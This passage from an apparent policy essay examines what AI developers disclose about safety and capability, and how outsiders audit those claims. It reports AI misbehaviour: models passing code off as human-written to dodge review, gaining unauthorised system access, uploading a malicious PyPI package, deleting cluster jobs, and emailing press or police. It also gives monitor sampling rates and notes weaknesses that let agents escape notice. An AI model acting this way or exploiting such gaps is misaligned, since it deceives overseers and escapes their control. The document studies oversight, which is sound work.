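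Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about a project's goals and governance, since competitors who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to rush. In the 2013 model, this amounts to lowering enmity, *e*. If *e* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a lead of 0.15 would support a safety level of 0.6, which previously required a lead of 0.3. He found openness about capabilities harder to judge, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

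Even information about how careful a developer will be can do harm if only one side is careful. Suppose the leader that is ahead by 0.3, with enmity at 0.5, proves that it will keep its safety at 0.8 instead of 0.6. The laggard can now win with a safety level just under 0.5, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. The winner is then less careful than the leader would have been at 0.6.

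If both teams commit to complete safety, the leader wins without any risk of disaster. Its payoff rises from 0.6 to 1, and the laggard's rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The laggard could still get almost 0.7 by cheating, so the agreement would need verification.

An experiment offers some evidence on how people react to the two kinds of information. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied.

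In the fullest statistical models, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that effect was less robust. On this evidence, seeing a rival behave carelessly matters at least as much as seeing it ahead. This is tentative, because the researchers looked for these patterns after the data did not support their original hypotheses. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

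### Can a company reveal one without the other?

Bostrom's separate verdicts are useful only insofar as a company can be open about one thing without revealing another. Some facts about how careful a company is reveal little about its capabilities, such as whether it monitors its test systems or how quickly it reports an incident. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggested that developers exchange information, much of which is of this kind, including reports of near misses and evaluation methods.

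Some disclosures reveal information about both safety and capability. Suppose a developer reports that AI now makes its research three times as fast. Rivals and regulators need that figure to judge whether safety work is keeping up and whether the developer is respecting an agreed pace. But rivals can also use it to estimate when the developer's next model will arrive, and may conclude that they are falling behind. Giving a range, or stating only that the figure is below an agreed limit, would reveal less. Even an announcement that a company has tightened its safeguards can reveal capability, if its policy is to tighten them when a model crosses a danger threshold. The problem is worst for agreements on pace, because nobody can check a limit on capability without learning something about capability. Some technical methods aim to reduce this problem by proving compliance without revealing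 anything else.

A warning about a danger can also reveal how advanced a laboratory is. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a laboratory that finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publication helps defenders prepare, but it also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory is ahead, because advanced laboratories find such dangers more often. In Ding's worked example, 70% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up its research if it believes there is more than a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced.

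In Ding's example, which uses invented numbers, advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so only 18% of them publish warnings, compared with 28% of other laboratories. Knowing this, the rival treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress, but still speeds up after 61% of warnings. If laboratories can instead report confidentially to defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the share of laboratories that report the danger, publicly or confidentially, rises to between 31% and 33%. The example shows that laboratories' choice of audience can matter as much as what they disclose.

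Ding also found that warnings make an accident less likely overall, even if they lead a rival to speed up, as long as the laboratory giving them gains only a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Outside rewards, such as subsidies or good publicity, can undo this. When Ding raised the reward far enough, the rival sped up after every warning, and accidents became more likely than if nobody could publish warnings.

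Events in 2026 fit parts of this account. In April, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding cautioned that whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans cannot be determined from public records. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress. The company reported that it started concentrated work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Since rumours were enough to prompt this work, a company would only partly protect itself from such reactions by keeping quiet.

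### Attackers, imitators and the temptation not to look

Some disclosures are dangerous regardless of how rivals react. A full account of how a model found a software flaw could help criminals exploit it before anyone repairs it, and a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief get past them. When Anthropic announced the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, it published summaries and sent the details of unrepaired ones privately to people who could fix them. Ding lists the work of removing sensitive details among the burdens that discourage laboratories from reporting. Removing them also leaves the public with less evidence for checking a laboratory's claims.

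Competitors can also copy what a company discloses. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, so a company that publishes the technique may also improve its competitors' products. If they catch up as a result, the company's lead shrinks, and in the 2013 model a smaller lead means less safety. Bostrom pointed out that timing matters, because knowledge shared long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway. A leader might also make sharing conditional, and *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research.

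Finally, a duty to disclose can discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a test costs a company 1 and has a 30% chance of finding a fault, and finding the fault early saves 5. The expected saving is 1.5, so the test is worth running. If the company must publish any fault and the bad publicity costs it 3, the expected saving falls to 0.6, which is less than the cost of the test, so the company does better not to run it. It can then say truthfully that it knows of no fault. To avoid this, a rule has to require companies to run the test as well as publish the result, or let someone outside the company choose what to test.

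## What do AI companies disclose, and what do they keep back?

To judge how careful a rival is, a company can start with four kinds of public document: safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and incident reports. A system card describes one model's tests and safeguards at release, while a risk report assesses the dangers from everything the developer is running. Anthropic publishes unusually long documents of all four kinds, so they show roughly how much a rival can learn from a relatively open developer.

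### What the documents contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, took effect on 8 July. It covers what Anthropic may redact from its risk reports, how outsiders review those reports, and which of Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors. Rivals can hold Anthropic to the policy only until Anthropic changes it, as it did in February when it dropped its promise to pause.

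Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. The two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters against dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also contributed. Some of the results are embarrassing. In one example, the model tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

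This kind of candour can bring a company bad press. In 2025, Anthropic reported that an earlier Claude model, when placed in scenarios involving serious wrongdoing, would sometimes lock users out of systems or email the press and police. Many news articles then criticised Claude, and some observers complained that the press was punishing the company that had looked for the problem.

Other developers have published safety information late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI*. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report for every significant new model, though the promise arguably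 did not require it to publish on the day of release.

Risk reports are a newer form of disclosure. Anthropic published the first under its current framework, *Risk Report* (2026), in February and plans another every three to six months. The report covers both the models Anthropic sells and those it uses only internally. For each danger, Anthropic estimates both the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

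Incident reports vary most in how much a reader can check. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs. After Anthropic replied to questions from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, his office listed what the company had not fully answered, including which models and dates the review covered, whether there were other incidents, and how a model had tried to obtain money.

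Anthropic later published the transcript of an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic judged that its actions were consistent with knowing it was not. Anyone can read the transcript and dispute that judgment, which would be much harder with only a summary.

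### One risk report, as a rival might read it

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering events up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to an analysis on a cybersecurity blog, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution. A rival can therefore learn less from the labels than from the details of Anthropic's safeguards and mistakes.

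The most useful of these details concern how much of its models' internal activity Anthropic checks. It samples 25% of the consequential actions that models take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. If an agent misbehaved in 100 separate exchanges and the monitor sampled each one independently at the 0.2% rate, it would have only an 18% chance of seeing any of them. At the 25% rate, it would have a 94% chance with ten exchanges. A rival can therefore tell that Anthropic watches its coding agents fairly closely and much of its other traffic very little.

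Anthropic also admitted to a large gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, about 50,000 contractors who rated the company's models had access to them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

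In another case, an agent working for an employee deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because its monitoring did not cover the agent. An outside inspector with full access would face the same difficulty, because there is no monitoring record to disclose.

The redactions mostly concern ways around Anthropic's defences. The company wrote that its monitoring has simple weaknesses, but described them only in the unredacted version to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. It also listed ten controls that protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and redacted the caveats to six of them without saying which six. A rival can therefore learn that most of the controls have exceptions, but not whether, for example, access to the weights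 always requires two people's approval.

The report also describes the capability of an unreleased Anthropic system, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capabilities, however, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, inferred that it was probably the best model in the world and that the index understated its usefulness inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The danger of disclosing capability and care together is that a competitor that reads the figures as Mowshowitz did has a reason to speed up.

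A rival could reasonably trust Anthropic somewhat more after reading this, since a company determined to look good would have left out the contractor episode. Mowshowitz was moderately reassured, on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". That assumption is very important, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have asked for an external review of the report but did not.

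Outside review made a difference to Anthropic's February report, which had about 45 pages on the risk of sabotage by the company's models and only five on the risk from automated research. Anthropic rated the second risk "very low". METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that those five pages did not adequately support the rating. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so readers can tell which of its judgments they have to take on trust.

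### What companies keep back, and why

The Fable 5 system card describes the model's training in less than a page. Anthropic calls the training data a "proprietary mix" of public information, private datasets and text generated by other models. It names its web crawler but gives no figure for the amount of data or computing power used. Companies withhold such details because rivals could use them to copy the model.

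Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 gives two reasons for redacting text. Some passages would directly help people misuse the company's models, and others were commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The second reason requires a company to weigh its own losses against other people's gains, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic partly addresses this by showing the redacted text to some outside reviewers and asking them whether the redactions are appropriate.

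Companies also say little about internal deployment, their use of their own models inside the company, including models they have not released. For an agreement on pacing this is the most important gap, because a developer could stop releasing models while its unreleased ones went on speeding up its research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of what to ask. Their questions include:

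- How much of the computing power that a company spends on running models internally goes to these models?
- For how long do the models usually work without a human steering them: seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What share of changes to the process for training new models does a human expert review?
- Has the company tried to get a model to fool its monitors?
- Who may use the models, and for what?

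Charnock and colleagues would include models that the public can also use, as long as the developer relies on them for sensitive work such as writing training code or testing other models. They suggest that developers report results on standard tests after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to resist disclosure. Reporting a jump in the computing power used for internal models could reveal a developer's plans and push competitors to automate their own research faster. Admitting that models work for days with little oversight could bring bad publicity or a regulator's attention. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality. They think this would deal with most of the commercial risks, but concede that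 a regulator might still dislike what it saw. Rivals would also see only the summaries, which they could not check, unless the regulator or third party published a conclusion.

### Do companies hoard safety research?

A method for making models safer does the most good if every developer uses it. Some critics argue that companies keep such methods secret because a safer and more reliable product attracts customers, and because describing the problem a method addresses can alarm the public or lead to regulation. If so, safety teams at different companies waste time solving the same problems, and a company may build a more capable model without a safeguard that a rival has already developed.

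Some evidence suggests that companies hold research back. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that OpenAI should publish more of it. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs.

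This evidence shows that research goes unpublished more clearly than it shows why. Writing a paper takes time, many results are small, and explaining how to defeat a safeguard may be too dangerous. The embargo also covered more than safety work, and some safety techniques would help competitors improve their products. The companies have also published important safety research, some of it jointly. Hoarding probably happens, but nobody outside the companies can say how much, or whether it has left anyone without a safeguard they needed.

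### Are companies becoming more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, gives Anthropic a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, but none on the question about how it uses customers' data in training.

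The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions and companies for the 2025 edition, so the fall does not measure a change in behaviour alone. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. There is little sign in the index that competition was making companies more open.

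The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices. The panel uses public material and the companies' answers to a survey. In one answer for the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic referred the institute to its own transparency website and said it expected to share more soon. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ in that edition, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or D−. A year earlier, Anthropic had received the best grade, a C, and Meta the worst, an F.

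The grades improved slightly while the transparency scores fell. The two indices measure different things, and a company can strengthen its safeguards without disclosing how it trains its models. A company can also earn a transparency point for a statement that nobody has checked, so a rival would not know how much to believe even if the company scored 95.

### What the law requires

Until recently, nearly all of this disclosure was voluntary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their safety practices and testing, and whistleblowers and outside evaluators would have legal protection.

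California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on its risks. Some information goes only to the state. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the large ones must also send summaries, normally every quarter, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what information about internal use a developer has to give.

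SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that lies in its framework or risk assessment can be fined, which makes its statements somewhat more credible. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Rivals cannot demand that text, though an investigator may later be able to.

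New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. But both states require reports only of very serious incidents, and the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

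Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than the other two by requiring large frontier developers to get an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require this. Rivals will then not have to rely only on a developer's own word, though how much they learn will depend on what the auditors examine and publish.

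The European Union relies more on disclosure to government. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can comply by following a code of practice. Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, including how they use the model to develop or test other models. The public may get only a summary. METR's (2025) template for companies that follow the code includes a section for estimating when their models will reach higher levels of risk. A rival would learn a lot about a company's plans from such estimates, so there is a case for sending them only to a regulator.

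Amodei supported the American state laws but now considers them too weak. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that it made sense to begin with transparency in 2025, when nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take and detailed rules might have missed them. Because the dangers are now clearer, he wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

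The federal government has moved some way toward getting access to models before release, largely out of public view. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary testing framework, under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

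By early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials may now know a good deal about how several companies' models compare. But if a company cannot find out which tests a rival took, what counted as a pass, or whether the government treats all companies alike, the testing gives it little reason to trust that rival more.

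### The hidden filter in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that a filter would quietly weaken the model's help to people building frontier AI models. Users were told when the biology and cybersecurity filters sent their requests to a less powerful model, but this filter was "not visible to the user". Critics noticed within hours. Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

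Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a filter would avoid speeding up the customers most willing to break that rule, whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

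Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and, within about two days of the release, had made the filter visible to users. The company now either sends such requests to a Claude Opus model and tells the user, or blocks them and gives a reason. The system card no longer contains the original description, though its list of changes records the revision. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves some of the original wording.

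Public disclosure worked quickly here, but only because Anthropic had described the filter. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have told whether the model was incapable or the filter was limiting it. Another company might draw the wrong lesson and leave a hidden filter out of its system card.

### What can a rival check for itself?

A competitor can check some of what a developer discloses without its help, but usually not the part that matters most for trust:

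| Document | What a rival can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The wording, and how it has changed | Whether staff follow it |
| System card | Results of public tests on a released model | Results for internal versions, and how the company trained the model |
| Risk report | Whether the reasoning holds up | Monitoring rates, unreleased models and redacted caveats |
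| Incident report | Published transcripts, and events that victims can confirm | Whether there were other incidents |

Even the results in the second row are hard to check. A rival that repeats a test may get a different score because it gave the model different instructions or tools, or because it tested a different configuration. For example, a test of Fable 5's hacking skills will mostly measure the older Opus model that answers when the filters intervene. Users can see those filters, but a hidden filter could make a model look less capable than the version its developer uses internally.

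Victims can sometimes provide better evidence of an incident than documents do. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models before it knew who was responsible, so OpenAI could not have denied that a break-in had happened. But many of the failures in Anthropic's August report, including the contractors' unfiltered access and the deleted jobs, had no outside victim to report them.

A company's statement that nothing else went wrong is the hardest to check, because the company itself may not know. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discovered its models' three break-ins only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its own past tests. If a rival had asked about such incidents a month earlier, Anthropic could have honestly said it knew of none.

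## How can outsiders check what a company says, and why believe them?

Even an honest company may not know what has gone wrong inside it, but outsiders with enough access may be able to find out. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but outsiders need the company's permission to read its internal records or question its staff. Deeper access lets them check more of the company's claims, but it also makes them depend more on its goodwill, which gives rivals and the public a new reason to doubt what they report.

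### Testing the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products. (Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper with Askell on cooperation, now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.) An outsider can test a public model and show that it will help with something dangerous. But the outsider learns little about the unreleased models the company uses internally, and nothing about how the company monitors them.

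Some developers let evaluators test a model before release. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 by sending it tasks over the internet, much as a customer's software would. METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 failed too few of them for METR to set one. It solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about what to measure.

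METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend in earlier models and partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. As models become too capable for the available tests to measure, evaluators have to rely more on what the developer tells them, unless they can write harder tests quickly enough.

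Even a perfect test of Mythos 5 would have covered only the model. The Hugging Face break-in also depended on how OpenAI had built its test environment and what it monitored, which an outside evaluator could not have examined by sending questions to a model.

### Reviewing the company's argument

An evaluator can instead review a company's argument that its models are safe, with access to some of the evidence behind it. METR did this for the five pages on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) objected in particular to a survey in which Anthropic's staff described how much the company's models helped them. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the research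 itself.

A reviewer of this kind can find a bad argument more easily than a missing fact. Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

A reviewer with access to the confidential version of a report can compare a company's public claims with its private ones. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still found a figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that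 one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was defensible, but a rival reading it would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its speed than the company's own numbers implied. The difference also mattered for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

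A compliance review is narrower. It checks whether staff followed a written rule, such as a requirement in the company's safety framework to run a particular test. Rivals who have agreed on common rules need this kind of check most, but a company with weak rules can pass it easily. Cotra has found companies' claims too general to check, and has also pointed out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

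### Auditing, and what each level can rule out

In a frontier AI audit, outside experts use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with a standard. Financial auditors work in a similar way: they read a company's confidential books and publish an opinion that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

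- people misusing a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks
- a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend
- theft of models or data
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal deployment and the way it makes decisions about safety.

An audit can go out of date within days because developers change their models and software often. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors list the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, investigate after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic checks for whatever changes daily.

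To make clear how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1:** Auditors mainly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. They can rule out some faults in that system, but not that the company has withheld something important. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
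- **AAL-2:** Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. They can rule out more of the problems that a test of one model would miss, such as a gap in internal monitoring. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3:** Auditors take even less for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. An elaborate deception could still get past them.
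- **AAL-4:** Auditors can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because neither the technology nor the organisations exist.

The invented checker who passed 90% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones can show why deception matters so much. Suppose there are 200 companies, half of them careful, and half of the careless ones doctor their records. A checker who takes records on trust passes doctored ones as often as good ones. That means passing 90 careful companies, 10 careless but honest ones and 45 that cheated, so only 62% of the companies that pass are careful. This would not persuade a rival that needs to be two-thirds sure. If doctoring didn't fool the checker, only 10 cheaters would pass instead of 45, and the figure would be 82%, which would persuade the rival.

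An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 may be enough when companies have little reason to cheat, such as when they share incident reports. An agreement on pacing would give them a strong reason to cheat, so rivals would want something closer to AAL-4.

Auditors can also be careless or too friendly with the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that could disqualify bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Several of the co-authors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI models. They know the work well, but their organisations may gain from greater demand for audits.

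### Putting evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argued that this lets evaluators check more deeply and protects secrets better, because they can examine live systems without the developer sending anything sensitive elsewhere. An evaluator who notices something odd can ask the engineer responsible. When an incident happens, the evaluators already know the systems and don't have to negotiate access.

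The arrangement also has risks for the developer. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, or find something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers vet the evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated projects and limit what they can take off the premises. Evaluators' contracts could also include cooling-off periods.

Charnock and colleagues examine seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle:

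| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what the agents can do; model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
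| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
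| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually a government if other remedies fail |

Several recommendations are meant to stop a developer from quietly controlling the result. If it refuses a request for information, it should give the evaluators a specific reason. It may redact sensitive details from their report, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. The evaluators should indicate whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The developer should then publish a plan for acting on the evaluators' recommendations that it accepts, and report on its progress.

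Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews as a temporary substitute where continuous assessment is not yet possible. They concentrate on the risks from a developer's internal use of AI, but suggest that embedded evaluators could later examine how well the developer protects its models from theft, or whether it is keeping to a limit on pace. That last check would be the most valuable to rivals, but no embedded assessment so far has attempted it.

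### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor and restrain the company's AI agents. According to METR's list of its work, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks doing similar work on OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. Both exercises uncovered previously unknown weaknesses that could let an agent escape notice.

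These results are good evidence that the evaluators looked hard, because a superficial inspection would probably have found nothing new. They are weaker evidence about how well either company protects itself overall, because one person working for three weeks can find weaknesses but can't determine how many remain. At Anthropic, the exercise also covered only some of the relevant systems.

Between those two exercises, staff from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how its agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues describe how little access these evaluators had. They could not put questions to the model involved, so they could not replay the episode with one detail changed, which would have been an obvious way to test an explanation of its behaviour. They also could not examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. The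 incident produced so much material that the evaluators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI had good reason to want a quick inquiry, and an imperfect one was more useful than none. But the evaluators still relied on the company to show them the right records, much like an auditor at AAL-1. If evaluators had already been working at OpenAI, they might have had time before the incident to arrange their access and learn how the company's systems worked.

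### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR's largest embedded assessment so far looked at how much AI is accelerating research inside Anthropic, a question central to any agreement on pacing. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, roughly nine times that of the March pilot. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

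Anthropic also gave METR the test scores of unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to those models. An outsider who sees only public releases can miss a model that the company is already using to help build the next one. Brinsa reported that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

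Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

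METR also tried to work out what had caused the acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and may learn nothing from the experiments.

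METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

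Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

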